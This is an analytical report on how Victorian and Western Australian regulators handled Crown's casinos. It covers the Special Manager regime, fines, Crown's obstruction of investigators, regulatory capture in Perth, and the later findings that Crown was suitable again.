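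Finkelstein thought the existing alternative, suspending the licence and appointing a manager to run the casino, would probably not work. The manager would have had to run the business in their own name and take over its contracts with staff and suppliers, and would have had no power to sell the casino's property to a new licensee. Many of Crown's staff would have had to move to the manager, which would have stopped the reform programme.

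Critics argued that Crown had forfeited its right to a casino and that leaving it in charge would damage public faith in licensing. Finkelstein called this view reasonable and wrote that there was no correct answer. The critics' case is stronger than he allowed, because his economic argument depends largely on the state being unprepared. He expected a buyer to appear, and most of the harm he feared came from the gap before one took over. Better legislation and a replacement manager on standby would have shortened that gap. One of the problems he listed with suspension was that it would lower the price CPH could get for its shares. He had a practical reason to care about the price, since he wanted CPH to sell, but protecting it comes close to the outcome the English judges had warned about, in which the old owner leaves with the money and the company keeps its licence.

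The commissioner, however, proposed much harsher terms than an ordinary second chance. Crown would have two years to reform under the control of an official who could overrule its board, and would lose its licence unless it proved it had changed.

### The Special Manager

That official was the Special Manager, a post new to Victorian law. The government accepted the recommendation in late 2021, and Stephen O'Bryan, a senior barrister, held the post from 1 January 2022 to 30 June 2024, according to the Victorian government. Bergin had wanted an independent monitor for Crown, but Finkelstein thought a monitor could only watch, and that an unsuitable company should not keep full control of its casino.

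Crown's directors and managers continued to run the business day to day. Under Finkelstein's design the Special Manager would stand over them with these powers:

- to attend meetings of the board, its committees and management, with all the rights of a director except a vote
- to direct the board to do something, or not to do it, where this would be in the casino's best interests or was necessary to comply with the law
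- to inspect all the company's books and require any director, employee or agent to hand over information, including advice that lawyers had given in confidence

Refusing a direction or withholding information would be an offence even if the person had not meant to break the law. The Special Manager would report to the regulator, with a copy to the minister, and neither could pass a report on unless that was in the public interest. Crown would pay for everything, including the regulator's costs. The access to legal advice mattered a great deal because Crown had used legal privilege to keep documents from investigators. The arrangement also fit Bant's account of corporate character, because it put someone inside the company for long enough to see how it behaved.

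The rule for the end of the two years was just as unusual. Normally a regulator that wants to remove a licence has to start proceedings and establish grounds, so if it does nothing the company keeps the licence. Finkelstein proposed the reverse. The regulator would have 90 days from the Special Manager's final report to decide whether it was "clearly satisfied" that Crown was suitable and that the licence was in the public interest. If it was not, or if it ran out of time, the licence would end. Parliament wrote automatic cancellation into the Act, so Crown would lose the licence unless the regulator was clearly satisfied on both points.

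A rule like this works only if the state can cope with the result. Scott told Planzer that the legislation contained an implicit assumption that Crown would fail, and that the regulator prepared for this with a plan that became known as Plan B. Parliament gave the regulator power to install an independent manager at the end of the two years, and the government negotiated binding agreements with Crown for an orderly handover. The regulator also retained receivers in advance. Crown paid for this work as well.

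### A new owner and larger fines

During the two years, Blackstone, an American investment firm, bought Crown Resorts in what the VGCCC described only as a multi-billion-dollar investment, and Packer and CPH kept no interest in it. The regulator approved the purchase on condition that Blackstone did not influence, or try to influence, Crown Melbourne's officers and staff. A new law required most of the casino's directors to be independent, and by March 2024 four of the six were. Nobody may now hold more than 5 per cent of Crown Melbourne without the regulator's approval.

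Finkelstein had recommended raising the maximum fine from A$1 million to at least A$10 million. Parliament raised it to A$100 million, and the regulator used the new power to fine Crown for conduct he had exposed. The Federal Court imposed a separate penalty in a case that AUSTRAC brought.

| Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | A$80 million | The China Union Pay scheme |
| November 2022 | A$120 million, in two fines | Letting people gamble for very long periods, and the plastic picks |
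| April 2023 | A$30 million | Cheque practices that raised the risk of gambling harm and money laundering |
| By mid-2023 | A$20 million | Underpaying casino tax |
| July 2023 | A$450 million, covering Crown Perth as well | Past failures to guard against money laundering |

The regulator fined Crown a total of A$250 million. Scott said the fines had to exceed Crown's profits from the misconduct but should not cripple the company. Whether they would deter an executive who thinks like Holmes's bad man depends on the chance of detection. The A$80 million fine was two and a half times the revenue from the China Union Pay scheme, so such a scheme would still be profitable if the chance of getting caught were below 40 per cent, counting all the revenue as gain and ignoring every other cost. The scheme began in 2012, and the regulator did not punish it until ten years later, after a royal commission.

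The fines also raised the question of whether Crown could pay its debts, which is part of suitability. In the AUSTRAC case, Crown told the court that paying A$450 million at once could affect its solvency, and its auditors would certify it as a going concern only with letters of support from related companies. The regulator investigated and decided that those companies would probably provide the support. This arrangement creates some tension, because Crown Melbourne is supposed to be independent of its parent group but relies on it for money.

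### The decision of March 2024

On 13 March 2024 the VGCCC decided it was clearly satisfied on both points. Most of its evidence came from O'Bryan, who found no maladministration and no illegal or improper conduct of the kind that had been widespread in the old company. He reported that the board was independent in practice as well as on paper and that the risk, whistleblowing and financial crime systems had improved. An independent expert whom the regulator had made Crown hire confirmed the work on financial crime. Other Australian regulators and police forces said they were not investigating anything relevant to Crown's suitability.

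Finkelstein wanted the regulator to consider only the inquiry reports and the Special Manager's reports, but it could also take account of its own disciplinary cases, which had gone badly at first. The commissioners wrote that Crown's responses immediately after the royal commission were not those of a suitable company. Crown contested matters aggressively until it appointed a new chair, who withdrew one combative submission and replaced it with a contrite one. Crown's attitude to the regulator changed soon after its chair did, which supports Bergin's view that people matter as well as systems.

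Some of the best evidence for letting Crown keep its licence had little to do with its character. Since December 2023, Australian residents have needed a card linked to a verified identity to use the casino's gaming machines, and they must set limits before playing. Crown commits an offence if it lets anyone play without a card. The card makes it harder to exploit gamblers or launder cash whether or not the company is honest. The commissioners relied mainly on changes of this sort, such as heavier fines and a duty to report breaches, in finding that the licence was in the public interest. The card system was then only three months old, so there was little evidence yet of how Crown behaved under it.

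Nobody had defined "clearly satisfied" in law before. Scott said the commissioners treated it as close to "comfortably satisfied", an Australian standard between more likely than not and beyond reasonable doubt. He said they reached agreement when they had no comfort that the evidence showed Crown was still unsuitable, which he admitted was a lot of negatives. The written reasons also use negatives, stating that there was "no evidence" that Crown was systemically exploiting gamblers or putting profit ahead of good governance. A lack of evidence against a company is weaker than clear satisfaction in its favour, although it counts for more when an official has spent two years inside the company looking for such evidence.

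The commissioners also accepted Crown before it had finished reforming. Scott thought two years too short to transform a large organisation, so they looked for sufficient progress. Crown was still carrying out three-year plans on risk and compliance, and the regulator ordered it to complete its transformation over the next three years and report on it. In 2021, Finkelstein had refused to treat a promise of reform as suitability. By 2024 much more of the reform was in place, but the regulator's confidence still rested partly on what Crown was going to do.

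In its response, *Crown reprieve must be ‘last chance saloon’*, the campaign group Alliance for Gambling Reform credited the government and the regulator with better protection of gamblers and warned Crown against any further breach.

### Crown since the decision

Between October 2023 and May 2024 the casino took bets from 242 people who had formally excluded themselves from gambling there, and the regulator fined it A$2 million (VGCCC, *Crown fined $2 million for self-exclusion breaches*, 2024). The regulator made its March decision during that period, partly because O'Bryan had found that Crown had reformed its exclusion programmes. The commissioners had expected isolated incidents, but there were 451 separate offences. It seems unlikely that they would have described the problem gambling issues as "comprehensively addressed" if they had known about these offences.

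The new card system also had faults. According to the VGCCC's *Reasons for Decision* (2025), 22 people could keep playing the machines after reaching their limits, and ten received cards in names other than their legal ones. The regulator considered a fine but issued only a letter of censure, partly because the rules were new and the cause was poor training, and partly because Crown had reported the 22 cases itself and disciplined the staff involved. Reporting its own failures was a real change for Crown, which had earlier hidden its tax deductions for a decade.

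A more worrying case came on 31 October 2024, about two weeks after the A$2 million fine. A person Crown had excluded for their own welfare walked past a security officer and gambled on an electronic table game for 14 hours and 40 minutes without a break. Staff did not approach them until an inspector from the regulator pointed out how long they had been playing. The VGCCC fined Crown A$100,000 in late 2025 and said the fine would have been higher if Crown had not been improving its controls. Crown did not dispute the facts and has since extended the card system to these games. But this was the same failure that Finkelstein had found most damning, and Crown again noticed it only after an outsider pointed it out.

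Crown's Sydney casino, which eventually opened for gambling, has also had problems controlling entry. In August 2026, it and Star's Sydney casino received fines totalling A$2.25 million after a 16-year-old got onto their gaming floors (Evans, 2026, *The Star Sydney and Crown Sydney fined for underage entries*).

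## How Crown outmatched its regulator in Melbourne

The Victorian Commission for Gambling and Liquor Regulation (VCGLR) regulated Crown Melbourne throughout the years of misconduct that Finkelstein described. It sent inspectors to the casino and could demand documents from the company, which risked punishment for contempt of court if it refused. But the regulator learned of much of the serious misconduct from journalists, a shareholders' lawsuit and the two inquiries.

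One possible explanation is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. Another is that the regulator wanted to restrain the company but was outmatched, lacking the information, staff, powers or political backing to do so. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because giving a captured regulator more powers achieves little.

### The China investigation

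In July 2017 the VCGLR began investigating the arrests of 19 Crown employees, whom the company had left in China despite repeated warnings. On 31 August Joshua Preston, by then the chief legal officer of Crown's Australian resorts, gave the regulator a presentation on the background to the arrests. In *Crown Melbourne and the regulator*, from the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, Finkelstein later compared the presentation with what Crown knew at the time.

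In 2015 the Mintz Group, a risk consultancy, warned Crown that Chinese police intelligence units monitored "people who work in the gambling business". Preston's presentation changed this to "people engaged in gambling", which made a warning about Crown's staff look like one about its customers. It left out the consultancy's report that police in Guangdong had new orders to watch the marketing of foreign casinos more closely. It also stated that Crown had produced no promotional material for distribution in China, but Crown had shipped such material, including invitations to a competition with a $1 million prize, to its overseas offices with instructions for distributing it there.

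Crown said it had not meant to mislead anyone and that Preston might not have known about the material. Finkelstein accepted that both might be true, but thought Preston should have checked. The regulator did not discover the change of wording until March 2019, more than 18 months later, according to the *Final Submissions of the Victorian Commission for Gambling and Liquor Regulation* to the royal commission.

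Getting documents was slow from the start. In September 2017 an investigator emailed Crown to ask for board minutes, risk plans and the instructions it had given its staff in China. Nobody replied, so he asked again in October. Neither email set a deadline, and Crown chose its own, about two months away. It then withheld advice from the law firm WilmerHale, claiming legal privilege. Timothy Bryant, who took over the investigation in November, switched to formal notices under the Casino Control Act in January 2018. Crown sent more documents, many with passages blacked out as irrelevant or privileged, and said in February that it could find no other unprivileged documents about risks in China.

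Crown added that it was restoring old backup tapes for a class action by shareholders, who were suing over the effect of the arrests on its share price. The search for that lawsuit turned up many documents, and Crown delivered further batches in June, September, October and December 2018 and in March and June 2019. Finkelstein thought that without the class action the regulator would presumably never have received the documents found this way.

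Crown said that it had put considerable resources into answering the notices, that the tapes had caused delays, and that Preston had been in charge of producing the documents. Its law firm, MinterEllison, argued that a document search for a lawsuit would inevitably be more extensive than the response to about 20 notices and requests. This is a weak excuse, because the notices were also legally binding and Crown had shown that it could search the tapes when a court required it.

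Crown also read the notices narrowly. The regulator had asked for any record that identified risks in China. During interviews that March, executives mentioned business plans for the high-roller department, one of which discussed the Chinese government's opposition to foreign casinos and its likely effect on trade. Crown said the notice did not cover these plans because they concerned "market outlook". The regulator asked why it should not treat the omission as a breach, and in August sent a new notice listing everything still outstanding.

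### Answers without an oath

Bryant interviewed Crown's executives between March and May 2018, with Preston and Richard Murphy, a senior partner at MinterEllison, in the room. One of the executives was Jason O'Connor, who ran the high-roller department and was among the 19 people arrested. Bryant showed him a Reuters article from February 2015 about China's campaign against foreign casinos. O'Connor said he had known of a general crackdown on corruption but not of one on casinos. But a colleague had emailed him that article the day after Reuters published it, and he had replied that everyone needed to take extra care. Days later he circulated a meeting agenda that suggested avoiding travel to mainland China.

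Barry Felstead, who ran Crown's Australian resorts, told Bryant he had understood that the police questioned one employee about a customer. But O'Connor had told him in an email at the time that the police seemed to suspect the employee of organising gambling. Felstead had also approved the letter Crown wrote for the police.

Both men gave Bergin accurate accounts in 2020. O'Connor attributed his earlier answers to memory loss, caused by the trauma of his detention and by an infectious disease. Felstead said he had prepared properly for Bergin's inquiry but not for Bryant's interview. Finkelstein was willing to accept that illness and poor preparation had played a part. But neither man corrected his answers afterwards, and neither did Preston or Murphy, who had heard them.

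The VCGLR could make people attend an interview but could not put them under oath, and it thought this partly explained their lack of candour. It is hard to say how much difference an oath would have made, because by the time the executives faced Bergin, journalists had published the main allegations and her lawyers had the emails. Bryant had lacked many of the important documents when he asked his questions.

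### The report that still called Crown suitable

On 8 June 2018 the regulator sent Crown a summary report concluding that the company had failed to identify and assess the risks to its staff. Preston told Murphy to "push back hard". Crown disputed every adverse finding and accused the investigators of confirmation bias. In September Murphy urged the regulator to close the case.

A fuller draft followed in May 2019. The investigators had found by then that the 2017 presentation was misleading, and they severely criticised Crown's risk management. They still concluded that Crown was suitable to hold its licence and proposed recommendations. The board of Crown Resorts, the parent company, objected even to this. In June it decided to ask the regulator to give the responsible minister only a short summary with Crown's response attached. If the regulator refused, the directors would consider seeking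 an injunction. Crown then accepted "in principle" that it could have dealt more directly with the risk of legal action abroad, its first concession in nearly two years.

A month later the television programme *60 Minutes* interviewed Jenny Jiang, one of the jailed employees, and the regulator paused its report to look into her allegations. Crown's lawyers ignored the regulator's letter asking how to contact the former staff. After a formal notice they supplied the details, but said Crown would release the staff from their duty of confidentiality only if Crown could take part in the interviews. Crown gave up its claim of privilege over the WilmerHale advice in January 2020, after filing evidence in the class action.

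The VCGLR delivered its final report on 19 February 2021, 18 days after Bergin delivered hers, although its investigation had started two years before her inquiry. In December 2020 the VCGLR had asked Crown to make the same admissions to its own regulator that the company had already made to Bergin.

### A licence review without the arrests

In June 2018, the regulator sent Crown the summary report on China and published its sixth periodic review of Crown, which found the company suitable. The review expressly left out everything the regulator had learned about the arrests.

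The VCGLR had intended to include the investigation's findings in its review, but Crown had not produced all the documents in time and the law did not allow the review to run late. Crown also threatened to seek an injunction if the regulator included an unfinished investigation. The VCGLR took advice from a senior barrister and left the subject out. Crown had an arguable point about fairness, since it had not yet answered the allegations. But Crown's own delays were part of the reason the investigation was unfinished, and so helped keep the most serious evidence out of the review. The regulator later had a chance to reopen the question of suitability with its 2019 draft.

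Recommendation 17 of the review's 20 concerned junkets, whose operators brought pooled gambling money to the casino for groups of players. Crown's internal control statements, the procedures that the regulator must approve, did not require it to find out how much each player had contributed, so a player could use a junket to hide the source of the money. The regulator told Crown to carry out a "robust review" of the relevant statements by 1 July 2019, with outside help and input from AUSTRAC. Crown responded to the draft with "Recommendation supported".

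At a meeting in September 2018, Crown's representatives said they did not understand what the recommendation required. This surprised Jason Cremona, the official overseeing it, who thought the review had explained it clearly. In October the regulator explained again that it wanted to see the gambling of individual junket players. Cremona wrote in November to offer further clarification and got no reply. In January 2019 Crown reported that it had met AUSTRAC and was developing a new anti-money-laundering programme, which was not what the regulator had asked for. Cremona and his colleagues checked with AUSTRAC and learned that Crown had not discussed a review of its control statements, only its supposed uncertainty about the recommendation.

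On 23 May 2019 the regulator warned Crown in writing that it might miss the deadline. Michelle Fielding, a compliance manager at Crown, phoned Cremona the same day and told him that Preston was furious and would most likely call the Minister. She later testified that Crown's director of corporate affairs had told her to pass this on, and that she had felt uncomfortable doing so. There is no evidence that anyone called the Minister.

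The regulator's letter had more effect than eight months of meetings. A week later Crown sent the control statements to AUSTRAC, which declined to comment on them. In early June Crown asked Neil Jeans, a money laundering expert, for his opinion. Jeans told the royal commission that Crown had wanted only a limited review of some documents, that it took him less than half a day, and that he had not charged for it. On 1 July Felstead wrote that Crown had implemented the recommendation. Crown had listed its general anti-money-laundering programme as a control in each statement and added a standard reference to criminal influence to those that lacked one, but neither change gave the regulator any information about who the players were.

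Cremona did not think Crown had done what was required. But if the regulator said so, it would have to order a second review, which he did not trust Crown to carry out properly. The VCGLR therefore accepted that Crown had met the recommendation, recorded its dissatisfaction and commissioned its own review from a firm called Senet Legal. Crown adopted Senet's changes, which included closer checks on junket players, shortly before it suspended its junket business in August 2020. Finkelstein thought the regulator was perhaps wrong to accept Crown's claim but had reached a satisfactory outcome. But the new checks came about two years after the original review, and the regulator had to arrange the work itself while officially crediting Crown with compliance.

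Crown said it had complied, arguing that its anti-money-laundering programme was the main protection and that it had later stopped dealing with junkets. But AUSTRAC supervised that programme, while the VCGLR relied on the control statements. Finkelstein inferred that Crown did not want to ask junket players where their money came from in case they took their business elsewhere.

The VCGLR described a similar pattern in Crown's response to other recommendations:

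- It had asked for an assessment, with outside advice, of how well Crown managed risk. Crown hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the design of its system on paper, then reported that the system was effective.
- It had asked Crown to review how many staff it needed to help problem gamblers. Crown reported that it had done so and that 12 people were adequate. The manager in charge later testified that nobody had carried out a study, and in 2021 Crown proposed adding the equivalent of another 14.25 full-time staff.
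- Crown reported that staff would approach certain customers before they had spent 12 hours at the casino. Under the actual policy, staff checked on them only after 12 hours or more of continuous play.

### A promise to cooperate

In October 2020 the VCGLR began disciplinary action over Crown's background checks on people involved in junkets. One player had been under a United Nations travel ban because of his links to a former president of Liberia. That December Helen Coonan, who chaired Crown, met the regulator and spoke of open communication and of working together on the company's "shortcomings".

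Five weeks later, at the disciplinary hearing, Crown Melbourne's chief executive, Xavier Walsh, conceded that the casino should not deal with the people named in the case but maintained that its checks were robust. Neither he nor Crown's lawyers mentioned a draft report by the consultancy FTI that had found weaknesses in those checks. MinterEllison had sent the draft to Preston in September 2019, but it is unclear whether Walsh had read it. In April 2021 the VCGLR fined Crown A$1 million and barred it from running junkets without permission.

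Walsh later admitted the approach was a mistake and said he had followed legal advice. Coonan blamed the board, which appointees of James Packer's company still dominated, and said she had argued against the approach at board meetings. Finkelstein accepted neither excuse, since the company was responsible for its directors and did not have to follow its lawyers' advice.

### What the state had given away

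The regulator had also lost much of its capacity. When Victoria created the VCGLR in 2012 by merging its gambling and liquor regulators, the two had about 287 staff and a combined budget of A$41.3 million. Over the next four years, the merged body's budget and staff fell by around 30 per cent, according to *Regulating Gambling and Liquor* (2017), a report by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office. The old gambling regulator had a team that worked only on the casino, but the VCGLR rotated all its inspectors through the casino without enough training. It also paid too little attention to money laundering, responsible gambling and people the police had banned. Managers set a target number of inspections, which encouraged superficial ones.

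By late 2019 the VCGLR had a dedicated casino team again. But the law still did not let it act against suspected money laundering or receive AUSTRAC's information about it, as the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Follow up of Regulating Gambling and Liquor* (2019) pointed out. The regulator could only pass on what its own inspectors noticed.

The police had also reduced their presence. A Casino Crime Unit worked at the Melbourne casino around the clock from the casino's opening until Victoria Police disbanded the unit in 2006. A senior officer told the royal commission that serious money laundering also ran through banks, other businesses and online platforms, so a base at the casino did little to help police investigate it. That may be true of large syndicates, but a base there would have helped police investigate the people who were carrying bags of cash into the casino.

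In 2014 Victoria agreed to limits on its own power as part of a deal that extended Crown's licence by 17 years and allowed the casino 40 more gaming tables and 128 more gaming machines. Greg Barber, a Greens politician, called the deal's compensation clauses "absolutely extraordinary" and predicted that casinos in other states would want the same, according to GGRAsia's *Victoria nods 17-year licence extension to Crown Melbourne* (2014).

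The Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence's *Limitations on government action* explains the clauses, which appeared under the heading "Regulatory Certainty". The state and the regulator promised not to cancel or vary the licence on public interest grounds, or raise the casino tax, without Crown's consent. They also had to compensate Crown, up to A$200 million in each parliamentary term, if they took other actions without its consent, including lowering maximum bets, restricting the loyalty scheme, and making players set limits in advance in most circumstances.

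A company that pays for a long licence has an understandable interest in stable rules. The state could still cancel the licence if Crown was unsuitable, and it owed no compensation for measures that arose directly from disciplinary action. But the main effect was that the state could have to pay Crown for measures that would protect gamblers. Finkelstein worried that this might discourage the state from acting even when Crown's own failures had caused the harm. He cited a 1725 case in which an English court dismissed a highway robber's claim against his partner for a share of the proceeds.

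The regulator also had little leverage because the law set a low limit on fines. Its fine for the junket breaches was the largest the law allowed. Gamblers lost about A$1.68 billion at Crown Melbourne in 2018–19, so the fine equalled a little over five hours of the casino's takings.

### Captured or outmatched?

The evidence points mostly to an outmatched regulator. The VCGLR's officials pursued the China documents for three and a half years and repeatedly explained to Crown what Recommendation 17 required. If the regulator had already been on its side, Crown would have had little reason to threaten it with injunctions and calls to the Minister. None of these episodes depended on personal ties between officials and casino staff, which became an issue in Perth.

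The lawyers assisting the royal commission were more critical, arguing that the VCGLR had not shown that it was willing to take meaningful enforcement action. The regulator objected, citing its final China report and the A$1 million fine as major recent examples. Both came after Bergin had reported, so they are weak evidence of what the VCGLR would have done without her report. The Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence noted that the VCGLR also had an older contract with Crown that let it inspect all the company's records and send a representative to its meetings. Missing legal powers therefore cannot explain the whole failure, some of which came from a lack of staff and some from caution. Bryant was reluctant to accuse O'Connor and Felstead when he testified, although he had written privately about "possible misleading statements". A regulator that expects to lose a fight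 may avoid it, which can look much like capture from outside.

The state's interests were more clearly divided. It had asked the VCGLR both to keep criminals out of the casino and to hold Crown to a contract that encouraged the riskiest part of its business. The contract required Crown to try to remain Australia's "dominant" casino for commission-based players, the high rollers whom junkets often brought. In 2021 the VCGLR complained that Crown had suspended junkets without consulting it, and said this was hard to reconcile with that obligation. Yet it wrote in the same submission that there were sound reasons to ban junkets.

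### New powers for the regulator

Finkelstein's main recommendations match the tactics that Crown had used:

| Problem | Recommended change |
|---|---|
| Crown withheld information and misled the regulator | A duty to cooperate, with full and frank disclosure, and an offence of giving false or misleading information |
| The regulator learned of breaches from other people | A duty to report serious breaches, including likely ones |
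| Executives gave wrong answers in interviews | Power to question people on oath and to demand sworn written statements |
| Crown chose its own experts and limited their work | Power to make the casino hire and pay an expert whom the regulator approves, on terms it approves |
| Crown could claim to have followed a recommendation when it had not | Power to order compliance with recommendations from a suitability review |
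| The regulator had to pay for disciplinary cases | Power to order the casino to pay costs |

The duty to cooperate is probably the most important of these. Under the old law, Crown could argue that a document fell outside the wording of a notice, and the regulator could not ask for a document it did not know existed. The new duty requires the company to volunteer anything relevant to the regulator's work. Britain's Gambling Commission already expected this of its licensees and could suspend or cancel the licence of one that did not cooperate with a review. A company may still hide things if it thinks nobody will find out, so the duty works best alongside sworn statements and independent experts, which make lying riskier and concealment harder.

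The VCGLR asked for the powers of a permanent royal commission, including access to legally privileged documents. It also asked for protection for whistleblowers, because Crown's former China staff had signed settlements and were reluctant to talk. Finkelstein gave the Special Manager access to privileged documents but did not include it in his list of new powers for the regulator. Once the Special Manager left, Crown could again use privilege to withhold legal advice of the kind that had delayed the China investigation, unless Parliament went further than Finkelstein had proposed.

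He also recommended repealing the clauses that required the state to get Crown's consent or compensate it, but only where Crown's conduct was one of the reasons for the state's action. If the state lowered maximum bets only because new research showed that high bets caused harm, Crown could still claim compensation under his proposal.

Parliament's new maximum fine of A$100 million is a more serious threat than the old one because it equals about three weeks of gamblers' losses at the casino in 2018–19.

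## Crown in Perth: a regulator too close and too thin

In Melbourne, Crown's managers delayed and misled a regulator that was trying to investigate them, but in Perth they seem to have had less need to. When the company faced allegations of money laundering, Western Australia's regulator, the Gaming and Wagering Commission, chose not to investigate. The New Daily (2022) reported that Crown's "persuasive" former legal chief had told the commission's members that the story was a media beat-up.

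This evidence came out at the Perth Casino Royal Commission, which began work in March 2021. Its chair, Neville Owen, had earlier led the inquiry into the collapse of the insurer HIH. He and two other commissioners had to decide whether Crown was suitable to run the Perth casino and whether the state regulated it adequately. Nobody had held an inquiry into either question since the state granted the licence in 1985, according to the commission's *Interim Report on the Regulatory Framework* (2021).

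The commissioners partly avoided the claims of legal privilege that had slowed investigators in Melbourne. Some parties agreed not to claim privilege over their documents, and in return the commissioners promised not to publish the contents. The commissioners also concluded that state law did not let them put hearing exhibits online, so members of the public watching the hearings could not read the documents that witnesses discussed.

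### A board that met once a month

The Gaming and Wagering Commission had seven part-time members who met monthly. It relied on officials from the Department of Local Government, Sport and Cultural Industries, who had many other duties. Bergin recommended replacing a similar arrangement in New South Wales.

The same few people held the senior posts in both bodies. Duncan Ord, who ran the department from 2017, also chaired the regulator. According to the Blue Mountains Gazette, Michael Connolly was at one time the chief casino officer, the regulator's deputy chair and the department's deputy director-general. He therefore oversaw the casino for the state, sat on the board meant to check that work, and helped run the department that advised the board. A part-time board member who doubted what Connolly said about Crown would have had few others to ask.

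The regulator, the Gaming and Wagering Commission, has since accepted much of the criticism. Its *Suitability Assessment of the Perth Casino Licensee* (2025) says that the Commission had no established channel of communication with Crown Perth, often left matters to the department and did little to enforce the rules on its own initiative. It accepts that this distance made crime at the casino worse and made Crown less open with the regulator.

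The law was also thin. The state's Casino Control Act did not deal expressly with problem gambling. A separate Act told the regulator to minimise the harm that gambling causes, but neither Act required the casino to have a code of conduct for this, as the law in Victoria and South Australia did. Crown Perth had written a code voluntarily, but the royal commission found that the casino's culture "prioritised profit over harm minimisation" and that it had used promotions and gifts to get people to gamble excessively.

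### Friends at the casino

Connolly began as a casino inspector, a job he held from 1990 to 2002, according to the Perth Casino Royal Commission's *Hearing Day 5* (2021). He became friends with two Crown Perth employees, went on weekend fishing trips with them from 2013, and sold one of them a boat. He stood aside as chief casino officer in February 2021, when the friendships attracted attention, and told the royal commission that they had never knowingly influenced him.

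Lawyers for the inquiry asked Ord whether Connolly had ever told him about these friends, one of whom Connolly had reportedly known since the 1990s. According to the Perth Casino Royal Commission's *Hearing Day 4* (2021), Ord said he did not recall any names and had not known who Crown's staff were below a fairly high level. A written register of conflicts would have shown what Connolly had disclosed and what his superiors had done about it.

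Connolly's denial may well be sincere, but it does not settle much, because people often cannot tell when a friendship is affecting their judgement. Conflict-of-interest rules therefore give the decision to someone else, so that nobody has to work out afterwards whether the friendship biased it.

Friendships like these also form easily in a state with one casino, even if nobody at the company plans them. An inspector works there for years and gets to know the compliance staff, who deal with the regulator as part of their job. If the inspector is later promoted, they will be negotiating with the same people. Rotating inspectors would reduce the risk, but Victoria's regulator lost expertise by rotating its inspectors through the Melbourne casino. Requiring officials to declare friendships and giving the affected decisions to somebody else would sacrifice less expertise, but only if somebody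 else knows enough to decide.

In February 2021, before the state set up the royal commission, the regulator, the Gaming and Wagering Commission (2021), said it would recommend an inquiry covering its own effectiveness, the department's, and any perceived conflicts of interest. By the end of the hearings, the department had admitted handling conflicts badly, and its lawyer described new rules requiring staff to disclose personal relationships with Crown employees. The final report still found that the regulator lacked sufficient expertise and criticised gaps in its code of conduct, including on relationships and gifts, according to *WA gambling regulator told to lift its game* (Ravlic, 2022).

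None of these findings showed that anyone had taken a bribe. After the report came out, the government sent it to the state's corruption commission, the police, AUSTRAC and the federal companies regulator. The gaming minister, Tony Buti, called this a "prudent measure", according to Business News Australia. Such a referral lets other bodies look for offences and does not imply that the royal commission had found any. The trade publication Vixio's *Western Australian Probe Finds Crown Resorts 'Not Suitable'* noted that the commissioners, like those in the earlier inquiries, had not held any individual officer to account.

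### The end of the junket rules

Western Australia used to approve junket operators. Crown wrote to ask the state to stop, according to the Perth Casino Royal Commission's *Hearing Day 35* (2021), and the state repealed the rules in 2010. This was not unusual at the time, since Victoria had left vetting to its casino in 2003, but it let the Perth casino deal with junkets without the regulator first checking who ran them.

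The casino's manual still contained some rules on junkets. In April 2017 Connolly approved changes to them under powers the regulator had delegated to him. The royal commission heard that he did so the day after Crown Perth's then compliance chief, one of the two friends, invited him to a pizza night. The timing looks bad but proves little about this decision, because friends who see each other regularly will often have met or made plans shortly before any decision one of them makes at work. The stronger criticism is that Connolly, as the compliance chief's friend, should not have made the decision at all.

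The interim report explains why changes like these could pass unnoticed. Western Australia's Act did not prohibit junkets or require operators to have a licence. It let the government make, change or repeal junket regulations without asking Parliament to amend the Act. The commissioners saw the advantage of this flexibility but worried that decisions about whether to regulate junkets at all might not get enough scrutiny. They compared this approach with Singapore's licensing system, under which apparently no junket operator had a licence as of June 2021. Depending on who runs it, a licensing system can amount to a ban or have little effect. By March 2023 Western Australia had banned junkets.

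There is more evidence of regulatory capture in Perth than in Melbourne, where officials had fought Crown for years. But the friendships cannot explain everything. The state repealed its junket rules three years before the fishing trips began, although one of the friendships was older. A lawyer had persuaded the members who decided not to investigate money laundering. A board that met monthly and had little information of its own could have made both mistakes without any friendships. The board's limited capacity probably also made the friendships more dangerous, because so much depended on one official.

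### Unsuitable, with two years to change

The royal commission delivered its report on 4 March 2022 and found that neither Crown Perth nor any related Crown company was suitable to hold the licence or help run the casino. The reasons largely matched those of the earlier inquiries: money laundering, junkets with criminal links, gambling harm and a lack of openness with the regulator.

The commissioners also criticised Crown Resorts for making many decisions centrally, which blurred responsibility and left nobody in Perth with a specific duty to watch for risks there. Bergin and Finkelstein had both worried about owners and parent companies having too much influence over a casino. In Perth, a distant parent company also let local problems go unattended.

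Like Finkelstein, the commissioners did not recommend taking the licence away. They proposed about two years of reform under an independent monitor. The Western Australian Government supported 49 of their 59 recommendations in full, eight in principle and one in part (*WA Government responds to Perth Casino Royal Commission*, 2023). The remaining recommendation would have mattered only if the state had lifted its ban on poker machines, which does not cover the casino's electronic gaming machines.

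Parliament amended the Casino Control Act to create the post of Independent Monitor, and the monitor's office opened in October 2022. Paul Steel, who held the post, approved Crown's reform plan, watched the company carry it out and reported on its progress. The post differed from that of Victoria's Special Manager, whose powers and legal deadline Crown Resorts' *Royal Commissions* also describes:

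| | Special Manager, Victoria | Independent Monitor, Western Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | To oversee Crown Melbourne, with power to direct its board | To approve Crown Perth's reform plan, monitor it and report |
| Subjects covered | Those the royal commission had identified, and any others the manager thought needed investigating | Recommendations that the minister had specified |
| Who made the final decision | The regulator | The minister, on the regulator's advice |
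| If nobody made a decision | The licence ended | The licence continued |

The last difference is probably the most important. In Western Australia, someone would have had to act against Crown. The minister could send a letter of censure, but needed the approval of the state's Governor to impose a fine or to suspend or cancel the licence. A government reluctant to close its only casino could simply do nothing.

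The Perth case cannot show whether this softer arrangement works as well as Victoria's, because Crown was also under pressure from Victoria. The Perth and Melbourne casinos had the same parent company and a joint anti-money-laundering programme, and regulators from the three states vetted Blackstone together before it bought the group in 2022. Crown's owners had strong reasons to reform the whole business while Victoria was threatening to cancel the Melbourne licence, and that threat may have led to some of the improvement in Perth.

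### Suitable again in 2025

The government initially gave Crown until September 2024. Steel completed his final report on 31 January 2025, and on 30 June the regulator recommended that the minister find Crown Perth suitable and take no action against it. The minister agreed (Western Australian Government, *Casino licensee found suitable by the Racing and Gaming Minister*). By then, Crown had run the casino for more than three years after being found unsuitable.

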